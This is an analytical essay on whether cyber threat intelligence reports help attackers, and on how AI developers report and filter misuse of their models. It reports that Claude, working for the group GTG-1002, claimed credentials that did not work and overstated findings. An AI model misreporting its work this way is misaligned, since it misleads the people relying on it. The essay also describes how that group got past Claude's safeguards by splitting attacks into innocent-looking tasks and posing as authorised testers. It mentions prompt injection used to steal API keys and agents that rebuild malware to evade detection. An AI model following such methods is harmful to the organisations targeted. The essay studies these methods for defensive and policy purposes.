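Bouwman and colleagues measured traffic, while other researchers have compared what groups did before and after particular reports. In *What happens when we unmask the hackers?*, Naumaan summarises one such study by her employer, the defence company BAE Systems. Exposed attackers tend to stop for a while, change their methods or get angry, although some continue as before. After BAE Systems and the consultancy PwC exposed a Chinese group in their Cloud Hopper report, the group replaced its main malware and began using separate tools and servers for each campaign. This made it harder for investigators to link its break-ins.

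BAE Systems found that attackers rarely retaliate against the companies that expose them, according to Dark Reading's *Disclosure Does Little to Dissuade Cyber Spies*. After the security company ClearSky investigated a group called Charming Kitten, the group built a fake ClearSky website to steal passwords from the company's staff and customers. Another group posted a video on how to disable the antivirus software of the company that had exposed it. Naumaan told Dark Reading that exposure forces attackers to spend money on new tools and servers, but that it matters less now because researchers often publish quick posts on social media instead of major reports.

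Students at Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs looked at individual groups in more depth. For Columbia SIPA's *The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (2020), they built timelines from public sources and interviewed people who track the groups. They left out releases that contained only hashes, addresses or domain names, because they thought these caused attackers too little trouble. Their study therefore covers the upper half of the Pyramid of Pain, which the traffic data hardly touch. Besides APT1, they examined seven groups:

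| Group | What became public | What the group did |
|---|---|---|
| APT10 (China) | The Cloud Hopper report in 2017, then a US indictment in 2018 | Stopped for 8 to 10 weeks after the report and disappeared after the indictment |
| Cobalt (criminal) | Many reports, usually after an operation had ended | Carried on, having already moved to new tools |
| APT33 (Iran) | Several detailed company reports | Carried on, with pauses that did not match the reports |
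| APT34 (Iran) | More than 25 reports and a large leak that identified members | Kept updating its tools, and stopped for 8 to 10 weeks after the leak |
| APT38 (North Korea) | Several reports and a 2018 indictment | Carried on |
| APT28 (Russia) | Several reports and a 2018 indictment | Paused for about three months after the indictment |
| APT29 (Russia) | Many reports, some during live campaigns | Carried on, sometimes more actively |

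Publishing technical detail alone rarely stopped attackers for long. Several of the clearest interruptions followed an indictment or the exposure of named people. APT10 disappeared, but the students think its staff and targets probably moved to other Chinese groups.

A public description of malware can have little effect on a well-resourced group such as APT29. After a 2014 report by the security company Kaspersky, the group rebuilt one of its tools within 26 days without halting its campaigns. In 2016 CrowdStrike traced the break-in at the US Democratic National Committee to another APT29 tool, which Symantec had publicly described the year before. The group also used news coverage of its attacks as material for new phishing emails.

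Columbia SIPA also concludes that disclosures forced the groups to become more sophisticated over time. This would be a serious objection to publishing, because other victims would face better attackers. But the study has no comparable groups that escaped exposure, and most of these groups had the money and motive to improve anyway. The students also saw only what became public, so a group that seemed quiet may have been working undetected. APT29 apparently did this. Many people thought it was inactive until another company found it using new tools in 2019.

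Slides from an RSA Conference talk on the same question conclude more confidently that public exposure is "a major trigger for behavioral change". This is consistent with the students' findings, since a group can change its tools and keep spying. The trigger for a particular change is harder to identify. Mandiant describes an intruder who installed a new version of a backdoor after the victim had begun investigating the break-in. The new version waited until a date months away to contact its server. If a report had come out that week, the change would have looked like a reaction to it.

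### Does one group copy another?

Criminals read about each other. In *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, Flores, Huq and colleagues cite leaked chats in which members of the Conti ransomware gang discuss security companies' public posts. The researchers write that attackers often learn about defenders' techniques this way, but they do not identify a method that Conti took from a report and then used.

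Naumaan gives the more specific example of Dragonfly, an Eastern European group that developed a new kind of watering hole attack, in which intruders tamper with a website that their targets are likely to visit. Middle Eastern groups later used the same technique, which she attributes to disclosure. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but she does not establish where the later groups learned the technique. They could have read a report, examined a compromised website or found the idea elsewhere.

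Copying is difficult to prove because most methods are widely shared. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025), another version of the study by Saha and colleagues, adds techniques that ATT&CK's contributors had overlooked in their own sources. Even with these additions, only 60 of 152 groups (39.5 per cent) had a technique that no other group used. When dozens of groups use a technique, the technique alone can't show whether one group copied another. An unusual detail, such as the reconnaissance script in the APT1 report, would be better evidence, as would chat logs in which attackers discuss copying a method.

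Even unusual malware can have an ambiguous origin. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* describes a backdoor that behaved like one the security company Acronis had recently documented but matched none of the published indicators. The original group might have altered its tool after reading the report, but the sample might equally be another version the group already had, or somebody else's imitation. Although it contained a threat group's name in readable text, Microsoft's AI analysis system did not attribute it, which was sensible because anyone can type a name into a program.

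Attackers sometimes plant false evidence. Olympic Destroyer, the malware that struck the 2018 Winter Olympics, contained features associated with several groups around the world, and investigators later traced it to an Eastern European one. Its makers must have known what investigators would recognise. Published reports are an obvious source of that knowledge, although a skilled attacker could also get it by studying those groups' malware.

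### Rebuilding malware from a write-up

Flores and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro tested whether their own reports could help someone recreate malware. They gave Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, the company's published analysis of an espionage toolkit used by a group called Earth Alux. The model wrote programs that imitated parts of the toolkit, including a backdoor and the way it communicated, first in one programming language and then in another. The researchers also note that models without safeguards against writing malware are easy to obtain.

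The result resembled the original to the extent that the report had described it, but a person would have needed some skill to turn it into working malware. Flores and colleagues do not give a success rate, say how long an expert would have needed to finish it, or report whether ordinary security software would have caught it. The test shows that a write-up can be a useful starting point, but not how much harm it could lead to.

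Robert McArdle, one of the Trend Micro researchers, told Assured (2025) that many detailed papers are "effectively a specification for what the malware does". In his view, more detail makes the malware easier to rebuild. That suggests publishers could cut some of the detail about how programmers built a backdoor. Defenders can often manage without all of it, but they do need to know what the backdoor does on a machine and what its traffic looks like.

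A more skilled model would leave less work for a person. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes VoidLink, a complete, professionally built malware framework that one developer made with a commercial AI coding tool. Analysts first thought a team had built it, and learned how it was made only because of a security mistake. This finding makes Trend Micro's reassurance about the need for expertise look dated. But it does not make reports themselves look more dangerous, because nothing in it indicates that the developer worked from one, and a report is less useful to a model that can design malware unaided.

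*Synthetic APTs* tested whether AI agents could imitate a group's behaviour rather than its malware. The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 instructions based on the ATT&CK pages of five groups, including APT28 and APT29, and let them attack two simulated networks that AI agents were defending. In each of the ten runs on an office network, the attackers took over between 2 and 12 machines, and 55 to 80 per cent of the techniques they used, depending on the group, appeared in that group's ATT&CK profile. The researchers conclude that an individual can now pass for a state-sponsored group.

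That conclusion goes further than the results. The agents imitating the five groups all began the same way, by scanning the network and guessing passwords, and differed only once they had got further in. None used phishing to get in, and none used custom malware or the groups' usual methods of covering their tracks. The office network also had preset passwords that helped the attackers move around. On the second network, which simulated two organisations with well-separated systems, the attackers were contained in nearly every run, whichever group they were imitating.

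More importantly, none of the 20 runs used an agent without a group profile. Such an agent might have broken into just as many machines, and since many groups share techniques, it might have matched a profile fairly well by accident. The experiment is therefore better evidence that AI agents can attack weak networks than that ATT&CK helps them do it.

Flores and colleagues want companies to keep publishing because they think defenders gain far more than attackers do. They advise publishers to consider how a language model could misuse a report and to test for this before release. A publisher could give the same model the same task once with the full draft, once with only its summary, and once with no report. The differences in the results would give a rough measure of uplift, and repeating the test with individual passages removed would identify the ones responsible.

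## AI developers' reports on the misuse of their models

Companies that run AI models can watch real attackers, because every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's computers. Trend Micro's researchers, by contrast, had to play the attacker themselves. Several developers now publish case reports on what they find. These are also threat intelligence reports, but they describe an attack as it appears in requests to the model instead of on the victim's systems.

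### From translation help to automated break-ins

In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five state-linked groups, two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups had mostly used the models for routine tasks such as looking things up, translating, fixing code and drafting text for phishing. OpenAI judged that its models added little to what attackers could already do with other tools.

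OpenAI publishes these disclosures as a series, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. The June 2025 edition describes ten cases of scams, covert influence and hacking. In October, OpenAI still found attackers using AI to make their existing work more efficient rather than developing new methods based on AI.

A month later the claims became much stronger. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that had handed most of its hacking to Claude. Google, which now owns Mandiant, reported the first malware that calls a language model while running, partly to disguise its own code. The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes productivity gains in reconnaissance, phishing and malware development, and by May Google was describing "industrial-scale" use. In September, according to CyberInsider, Google had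 still not seen attackers run a whole intrusion without people.

*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that in November Google's analysts found a system that compares widely used software before and after a security patch. The system uses the difference to work out what the flaw was, writes a program to exploit it, and runs the program against targets. Google believes this was the first attack in which no human took part at any stage.

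The series describes the most advanced known cases but doesn't show how common they are. Anthropic writes that it chose its latest cases because they were notable and novel, and Martin points out that the company gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse (*Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, 2026). Some of the most successful criminals may not have changed their methods much. BushidoToken, a blogger who tracks ransomware daily, sees smaller crews trying out AI attack frameworks but finds affiliates of leading operations such as Akira and Qilin "conspicuously absent" (*Top Ransomware Gangs &amp; AI Pentesting Tools*, 2026).

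### What a developer can see

A security company investigating a break-in has to infer from files, logs and network traffic whether the attackers used AI. In October 2025, the security firm Volexity concluded that a group linked to China was using language models, but warned that no single piece of evidence could prove this. The firm relied on the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and on some nonsensical decisions, according to The Stack.

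AI developers have a record of each request to their models, including the account that sent it and the time. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company's logs showed the group described in its November 2025 report mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday (*China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*).

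The group's software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate when Claude received them one at a time. The group also claimed to work for security firms doing authorised tests. The sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the campaign.

Developers can also see an attacker's failures and preparations. Claude sometimes claimed to the group that it had obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery. A victim's logs might show the failed login, but not that a model had made up the password. In an October 2026 influence case, OpenAI found Russian operators using ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Outsiders rarely see such reports, although the writers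 had an obvious reason to exaggerate their success.

### What it misses

The developer cannot see inside the victim's network. It may know that its model wrote a program to copy a database without knowing whether the program worked, what the attacker did with the data or when the victim noticed. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how the group used Claude. It had to investigate further to confirm a handful of successful intrusions among roughly 30 targets.

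Attackers also move between services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that they may use different models at different points in an operation, so each developer might see only part of it. The system that Google found in November ran some models on the attackers' own machines, where no developer can monitor their use.

Even the account that sends a request may not show who is making it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist who worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model. The hacktivist mixed his or her requests with those of the keys' owners, so the attack appeared to come from legitimate customers.

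Google is better placed than most developers because it can combine records from its Gemini models with Mandiant's investigations of attacks. Its evidence in the November case included comments in the attackers' code and stolen data on a server they used. OpenAI has to look for outside evidence in public sources. Its report *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) separates "AI activity" from "Non-AI activity".

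### GTG-1002 and the 80 to 90 per cent

In November 2025, Anthropic reported on a group that it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The operators chose the targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude then mapped the networks, looked for flaws, wrote and tested exploits for them, tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted the data it collected. The operators approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to exploitation.

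According to Anthropic, Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the "tactical work" independently. The company bases this estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity. At its peak, the group made several requests a second, far more than a person could type. This is good evidence of automation, but it doesn't show how many decisions Claude made and how many the operators had already written into their software.

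Anthropic does not define the unit behind the percentage either. In its two worked examples, Claude spent one to six hours on a stage that took a person 2 to 20 minutes. If the unit is time, people did about 1 to 14 per cent of the work, which roughly fits the claim. But an hour of an expert's judgement contributes more to an attack than an hour of a model trying passwords.

The figure also leaves out the work of building the system. Klein told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part and that people did it. He estimated that without Claude the campaign would have needed a team of about ten. The 80 to 90 per cent therefore describes how the group ran its attacks once experts had built the software, so it is weak evidence of what a beginner could do with Claude.

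### The missing indicators

Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that it offered nothing defenders could act on, since the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". A specialist who writes as djnn said such a report normally includes domain names, file hashes, techniques mapped to ATT&CK, phishing addresses and recommendations. The Stack notes that Anthropic didn't name any of the public hacking tools the group had used.

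Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave the company credit for coming forward but asked for different details: prompts, code samples, failures, and how often people had to step in. Beaumont's indicators would help a company find out whether this group had broken in, while Easterly's details would help defenders prepare for the next group to work this way. But her details would also be far more useful to an imitator than the indicators, because a working prompt shows how to get past a model's safeguards.

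Others questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused it of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. The security researcher Daniel Card called the report a marketing stunt, according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Anthropic benefits from publicity about how capable its model is and how well the company catches attackers. But it admitted that its safeguards had failed for a while and that Claude had invented results, which it would probably have left out of a pure advertisement.

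Anthropic has explained only part of its decision. Klein said the company had given indicators to technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had agreements, and that this was "just not something that we wanted to share with the general public". He gave no reason. Any further explanation is an inference:

- Anthropic may have wanted to keep tracking the group. Mandiant gave up some of its ability to do this when it published on APT1.
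- The indicators may have been of little general use, because authorised testers use the same public tools and leave similar traces.
- Some details could have identified victims or revealed how Anthropic detects misuse.

The first explanation fits best with Anthropic sharing the material privately. Worries about teaching other attackers could explain why Anthropic left out prompts, but not why it left out addresses. A lack of indicators can't be the reason either, since Klein said Anthropic had shared them.

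### A fuller report ten months later

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, and its section on hacking is much closer to what Beaumont and djnn had asked for.

| | November 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | One group, under Anthropic's own label | Several, including groups tied to Midnight Blizzard and ShinyHunters |
| Tools | General types, such as network scanners | Named attack frameworks and malware |
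| Indicators | None published | Published for several cases, including addresses and domains |
| AI's role | 80 to 90 per cent of tactical work | Varies by case, from coding help to hours of unattended work |

Martin writes that security experts largely welcomed the report and contrasts its indicators with OpenAI's reporting. OpenAI had also considered defenders' needs, though, and mapped attackers' behaviour to ATT&CK in its October 2025 report. Anthropic does not say whether the earlier criticism led it to publish more.

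AI developers also have a reason to publish less, because a developer that reports misuse draws attention to its own failure, whereas a security vendor that exposes an attack usually promotes its product. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's team for disrupting such threats and now works at Google, predicted that some headlines would report that attackers had used Claude but omit that the public knew only because Anthropic had investigated. He warned that companies will stop sharing these findings unless somebody rewards or requires it.

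### Malware that agents rebuilt

GTG-20006 is the case in the September report that matters most for the value of indicators. Anthropic considers its activity consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, also known as APT29, the Russian espionage group that MITRE's emulation plan imitates. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system. It also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests' connections to its own servers.

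AI agents monitored whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware. When one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the program, and they were designed to repeat this until no product flagged it. The group then deployed the new version. The operators intervened mostly to refine the agents' instructions.

Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders". Static detection recognises malware from a file's contents, using either a hash or a signature (a pattern in the code). A new detection used to force attackers to spend time rebuilding their tools. If AI agents do the rebuilding, attackers lose little time, while defenders have to find and analyse each new version.

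The mechanism is plausible, but Anthropic gives no figures to show that it worked this way in practice. It does not report how many times the agents rebuilt the malware, how long a rebuild took, what it cost or how quickly security products caught the next version. It also qualifies its claim that attackers can outpace defenders with "at least in theory".

ReversingLabs, a company that analyses malware, provides a partial outside check. In 25 days it received five builds of a stager, a small program that fetches the main malware. Each build had a different hash, so a defender relying on exact matches would have needed a new hash for each one. But fuzzy hashing, which gives similar files similar fingerprints, sorted the five builds into two variants. A defender who could recognise both variants would have caught all five. The company says it had classified the malware weeks before Anthropic's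 report appeared.

ReversingLabs sells this sort of detection, so it has a reason to show that the detection still works. It also concedes that it cannot tell from its data whether AI produced the builds. A human programmer could produce one new build every five days. UNC3886 was already replacing published hashes about that quickly in 2023, and hashes are the lowest level of the Pyramid of Pain.

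The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Anthropic's. Automated rebuilding probably makes lists of exact hashes go out of date sooner, and it may weaken code signatures if the agents change enough of the program. It does much less to hide what the group did once it was inside. Altered Wi-Fi settings, mass mailbox exports and unfamiliar devices registered on a victim's network remain suspicious whichever version of the malware the group uses. Microsoft had described the hotel Wi-Fi method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report. Anthropic writes that none of the operations depended on a technique new to defenders.

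### Could these reports teach misuse?

Any report that explains how GTG-1002 fooled Claude also reveals something about how to fool a model. Anthropic disclosed the group's two main methods, splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and posing as security testers, but did not publish the prompts. Other developers can use the description to look for the same pattern on their own services. It also gives attackers an idea, but one that was already familiar to people who try to get around safeguards.

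The September report would be more useful to an imitator. Anthropic describes several automated workflows stage by stage, including one that a group used to search for unknown flaws in security appliances, and lists the "skills", or reusable instructions, that attackers wrote for their agents. A capable programmer could use this as a rough design, but someone without that ability would still have to write the software, connect the tools and get a model to comply.

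Anthropic writes that GTG-1002's way of working has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Anthropic's own publication could have contributed, but public frameworks such as PentAGI are a simpler explanation. They provide much of the same software ready to download, and several groups in the September report used them or versions of them. When the first report came out, heise noted that another package, Hexstrike, already let AI agents operate more than 150 security tools. This evidence does not measure uplift, but an attacker who can download a working framework has little need to reconstruct one from a 13-page report.

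The reports are also ordinary web pages, so later models are likely to be trained on them. A model could learn from them that attackers pose as testers and divide up their work, which might help it recognise the next attempt or advise someone making one. Which effect is stronger probably depends more on how the developer trains the model afterwards than on the reports themselves.

Removing these reports could still hurt defenders. Thousands of documents explain phishing, but what Claude did for GTG-1002 is public only through Anthropic's account and articles based on it. A filter that dropped those pages would leave a defensive model with very little information about one of the first documented cases of this kind of attack. Developers also need examples of misuse to improve their safeguards, and Anthropic used this case to improve its cyber classifiers. Developers can share the riskiest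 material, such as complete prompts, privately and still publish the attackers' general method.

### Recording AI misuse in ATT&CK and ATLAS

MITRE's ATLAS, a companion to ATT&CK, catalogues attacks on AI systems. Like ATT&CK, it is organised by tactics and techniques. It also includes case studies and has entries for jailbreaks and for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read. One group in the September report, GTG-50020, used prompt injection against an AI vendor's automated testing environment to extract the API keys it held. That attack belongs in ATLAS because the target was an AI system.

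GTG-20006 is harder to classify. Its phishing and mailbox theft are ordinary ATT&CK techniques, whether a person or a model carried them out. Describing GTG-1002 requires both catalogues, because the group first deceived Claude and then used it to break into other organisations.

Microsoft tried to fill the gap in 2024 by proposing that MITRE add nine categories of attackers' use of language models, such as "LLM-informed reconnaissance", to its catalogues. MITRE added an entry to ATT&CK that year for attackers who obtain AI tools. Labels like these let developers compare cases without publishing a prompt and give an attacker practically nothing to act on. But they don't record how much of the work the model did or how often a person had to correct it, which is what Easterly wanted to know.

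The reports are also of limited help to victims, who see the intrusion but not the requests to the model. djnn asked how a response team could identify an AI agent on its network, and Anthropic's first report did not explain how. Google's November findings suggest a partial answer. According to Otto, the automated tools traded stealth for speed and left noisy traces, so defenders may notice these attacks by their pace even when they can't tell which model was used.

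## How hazard classifiers would label threat intelligence text

Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block in July 2026, when it made Claude Fable 5 available worldwide again. The list covers requests to a running model, but it also gives some idea of how a developer might label a threat intelligence report, because it shows which security subjects worry the company and why.

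### Anthropic's four classes

Anthropic sorts uses mainly by whether attackers or defenders gain more, and prohibits those that offer attackers far more. The prohibited uses include some methods that defenders regularly use, such as evading detection, because these can do so much harm and turn up so often in real attacks. High-risk dual use covers work that authorised testers do every day and that deliberately imitates an attack.

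| Class | Examples | Intended response | Closest ATT&CK tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, writing malware, hiding from security software, command and control, sending out stolen data | Block | Resource Development, Stealth, Defense Impairment, Command and Control, Exfiltration, Impact |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, stealing credentials, moving between machines | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users | Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Credential Access, Lateral Movement |
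| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction | Reconnaissance |
| Benign use | Log analysis, threat hunting, malware reverse engineering, news about attacks | Allow | None |

The last column is an inference, because Anthropic's list does not mention ATT&CK. Initial Access falls into two classes because Anthropic prohibits delivering malware by email but counts breaking in through a software flaw as high-risk dual use. Execution, Discovery and Collection have no clear counterpart. Even so, 11 of ATT&CK's 15 tactics fall at least partly into classes that Fable 5 should block. A filter that looked for these subjects in documents would flag almost every report that describes an intrusion from beginning to end.

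The benign class, by contrast, lists tasks such as threat hunting, which means searching a network for intruders who have set off no alarm. A hunter has to read and write about the prohibited subjects to do this. The prohibited list includes living off the land as a way of evading defences, while the benign list includes general IT administration. The ipconfig command can fall under either, depending on whether an intruder or support staff runs it.

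Anthropic's investigators use ATT&CK to describe attackers. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, applied it to a year of attacks that involved AI and found patterns that cast doubt on judging an attacker's danger by how many techniques the attacker uses. Counting techniques is probably an even worse way to judge a document, because a table of the techniques a product can detect might name hundreds of them without explaining how to carry out one.

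### Changes since July, and OpenAI's tiers

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on generally available models as conservative and says they "block most cyber work". The July list counted malware reverse engineering as benign, but according to an October version of Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program*, classifiers may interrupt malware analysis for anyone outside the programme. The rule might have changed, or the classifiers might only be raising frequent false alarms under the old one.

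The current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sorts work by who may do it. Malware analysis and writing detection rules belong to the lowest of three levels for verified users, while adversary emulation and developing offensive tools belong to the middle one. The page's examples of what Anthropic forbids at every level include extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent, but not command and control or hiding from security software. The strictest class therefore seems to have shrunk for vetted customers. Everyone else still faces blocks on penetration testing and exploit generation, even with the less restrictive Fable 5.2 that Pogorelec describes.

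Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that OpenAI also gives selected customers more access. According to the news site AlgeriaTech, OpenAI's middle tier in May 2026 was for threat intelligence staff and other defenders, while malware analysis and reverse engineering required an invitation to the top tier. If that summary is accurate, OpenAI put reverse engineering, a routine defensive job, among its most sensitive tasks about two months before Anthropic listed it as benign.

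### Requests and documents

An analyst might ask a model to summarise a report for the board or to write a detection rule for one of the attacker's steps. An intruder might ask it to write the program the attacker used. Only the last request is clearly dangerous, but a filter for pretraining data has just the report to classify. Applying Anthropic's four classes to documents is therefore a guess about what a developer might do, not a description of how Anthropic filters its training data.

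The guess is safer for models in use. Anthropic says the checks on Fable, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results. A vendor's report could therefore trigger a block when an analyst uploads it with a harmless question. The analyst would have done nothing wrong, and Anthropic says a block does not by itself mean that someone has broken the usage policy.

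### Six sentences, labelled twice

The six sentences below could appear in a report on the invented PDF break-in. The brackets stand for a line that a real report might print.

| Sentence | Class by topic | What an imitator gains |
|---|---|---|
| The group has attacked European logistics companies since 2024, probably for money. | Benign | Nothing |
| It emailed an employee a PDF whose script downloaded malware from a remote server. | Prohibited (malware delivery) | A common idea, with no script or malware |
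| The malware contacted its command-and-control server every ten minutes, always with the same misspelt browser name. | Prohibited (command and control) | A mistake to avoid |
| It scanned the internal network and found a database service that was still vulnerable to Log4Shell. | Low-risk or high-risk dual use | The name of a well-known flaw |
| The attackers then sent that service this request: [the full request]. | High-risk dual use (exploitation) | Text to copy and send |
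| Defenders can look for an office computer that contacts dozens of internal machines within minutes. | Benign (threat hunting) | A hint to scan more slowly |

Labelling by topic puts at least three of the six sentences in classes that Fable 5 should block, while labelling by actionability singles out only the sentence with the exploit request. The two methods also differ on which sentence is worst. A topic filter puts the sentences on malware delivery and command and control in the strictest class, although they would teach a beginner almost nothing. It puts the exploit request, the only line somebody could copy, in a milder class.

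A crude topic filter could also mislabel the advice to defenders, because an office computer that contacts dozens of machines looks like network scanning.

### Criteria for actionability

Two people labelling the same passage need a more exact definition of actionability if they are to agree. Five questions would cover most of it:

- **Specificity:** does the passage give the exact program, setting or request?
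- **Completeness:** does it include every step, or must the reader fill gaps?
- **Runnability:** can the reader use what is printed without writing code?
- **Novelty:** does it add anything to what public tools and documents already offer?
- **Exposure:** do systems still exist on which the method works?

The exploit request is specific and ready to run. It is incomplete because the reader would still need a reachable vulnerable server and a plan for what to do once inside. It adds nothing new, since every scanner detects Log4Shell and few servers should still be vulnerable five years after the flaw became public. MITRE's plan for imitating APT29 would score higher on completeness because it lists the later steps in order, with commands for each. The sentence about the misspelt browser name is specific but gives the reader nothing to run.

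Adding up the answers would be a mistake, because a complete, working exploit for a flaw that everyone has patched would get three points out of five despite being harmless. Anthropic avoids this in its draft scale for jailbreaks by scoring capability gain first. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, the scoring stops there. The gain also counts for less when an attacker needs expertise to tell the model's good outputs from its bad ones. The same reasoning applies to a passage with gaps that only an expert could fill.

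A filter that flagged only new information would pass almost everything in a training corpus, because the text is already public. But a model can still make an obscure page easier to find and adapt to a particular target. A more useful test for training data is how much effort a beginner would need to find the passage and use it without the model.

Novelty and exposure also change with time. A developer can retrain a request classifier when a flaw becomes common knowledge, but has to choose the training data for a model before training begins. Exploit details are most dangerous in the weeks after a flaw becomes public, when many systems are unpatched, but defenders also need them most then. A developer could leave the newest exploit details out of one training run and include them in the next. Descriptions of attacker behaviour don't become less dangerous in this way, because a patch can't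 stop people from opening malicious attachments.

### The Pyramid of Pain as a hazard guide

Answering five questions for every passage would take a long time. Bianco's Pyramid of Pain offers a shortcut, because the details hardest for an attacker to replace are often the ones an imitator could reuse. A hash identifies a file but can't recreate it, so it doesn't help an imitator. IP addresses and domain names mostly lead to somebody else's servers. A well-described procedure helps defenders for years, but a stranger can also learn from it how to carry out the same attack. A developer could therefore keep lists of indicators without review and focus on reviewing descriptions of tools and behaviour.

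However, this would protect the least valuable material. Most of the indicators would soon be out of date, as with the APT1 report, and a model trained only on the lower levels would learn little about how attackers behave.

The pyramid also fails as a measure of hazard in several places, because Bianco based it on what attackers lose, which can differ from what readers gain. Emailing malicious attachments is a technique, so it belongs at the top, but so many groups already use it that one more description gives an imitator practically nothing. A developer could correct for this by giving less weight to techniques that many groups use, although a gap in the record can make a common technique look rare.

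Exploits don't fit the pyramid well. The request in the invented passage is a trace in network traffic, which puts it in the middle of the pyramid, yet it is the most actionable of the six lines. The telecom advisory's description of disguised requests to Cisco routers is a real example. The name of a public attack tool is another exception because it leads to a finished program, even though it may be a single word.

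Even the hashes and IP addresses at the bottom of the pyramid aren't completely safe. Some public malware collections let users download a sample if they know its hash, and a listed IP address may belong to a hijacked router that others could break into too. The North Korean operators behind the fake job interviews used public lists to see which of their own servers researchers had found. A developer can use the pyramid to decide which passages to review first, but not as a substitute for reviewing them.

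### Scoring sentences by their wording

A developer who wants to remove or mark only the dangerous parts of a report needs a score for each sentence. Lee, Han and Yun (2026) built such a score for biology in *Mark, Don't Erase* and then adapted it to security. They insert a special marker before hazardous sentences in the training text so that the model can learn the content but refuse to provide it when the marker is absent.

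For security, they divided sentences into "practical" ones, about hands-on attack work, and "non-practical" ones, which discuss concepts or defence. A list of keywords defines the practical group. It includes terms for processor instructions, memory errors, web flaws and attack tools, as well as the identifiers of known flaws. A sentence encoder then turns each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences with similar meanings.

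Let *p* be the average of the practical sentences and *n* the average of the others. The direction from *n* to *p* is the hazard axis. A new sentence with the encoding *e* gets the score

cos(*e*, *p* − *n*)

which is the cosine of the angle between the sentence and the axis. It runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means that the sentence is closer to the practical end. Lee and colleagues marked every sentence above 0.20, which came to 34.9 per cent.

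The axis improves on sorting by subject because two sentences about Log4Shell can fall on different sides of the threshold. But choosing the threshold is difficult, and small changes have large effects. In the biology text, lowering it from 0.25 to 0.05 raised the share of marked sentences from about 25 per cent to 64.5 per cent.

The method also depends heavily on wording, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Their practical keywords include Wireshark and tcpdump, which defenders use to inspect network traffic, and the identifiers of known flaws, which appear in ordinary patching notices. Anthropic lists both log analysis and patching as benign. The keywords only select the sentences that define the axis, so a single keyword doesn't decide the score. But a defensive report full of these terms could easily score at the practical end.

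Some dangerous text is also likely to score too low. The keywords include no Windows administration programs, so the commands in the Volt Typhoon advisory might score low, even though a beginner could type them. Scoring each sentence separately also misses connections between sentences. A report can spread a procedure over five sentences that look harmless individually, or refer the reader to an appendix that contains the exploit.

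Lee and colleagues print a biology document in which the score marks 7 of 18 sentences at the threshold they used for most of their biology tests. One of the seven is an odd sentence to mark, because it explains which immune cells keep a common virus under control, not how to make a weapon.

Security text may be harder to sort than biology text. Lee and colleagues added thousands of harmless security documents to the training text because harmless and hazardous knowledge are closer together in security, and the model would otherwise refuse too much. The hazardous text came from a collection that other researchers had already selected as dangerous, so the 34.9 per cent figure does not indicate how much of an ordinary vendor report would be marked. Lee and colleagues also do not report how often security experts would agree with the marks. A developer that wanted to draw the line elsewhere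 would have to re-mark the text and retrain the model.

### When hazardous documents are rare

Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when most of its input is harmless. Suppose a developer has a million security documents, of which 1 per cent, or 10,000, are hazardous. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of the hazardous documents (its recall) and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones.

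| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 59,000 | 941,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 59,000 documents, of which 9,500 are hazardous, so its precision (the share of flagged documents that are hazardous) is about 16 per cent. To reach 50 per cent precision with the same recall, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5 per cent to just under 1 per cent.

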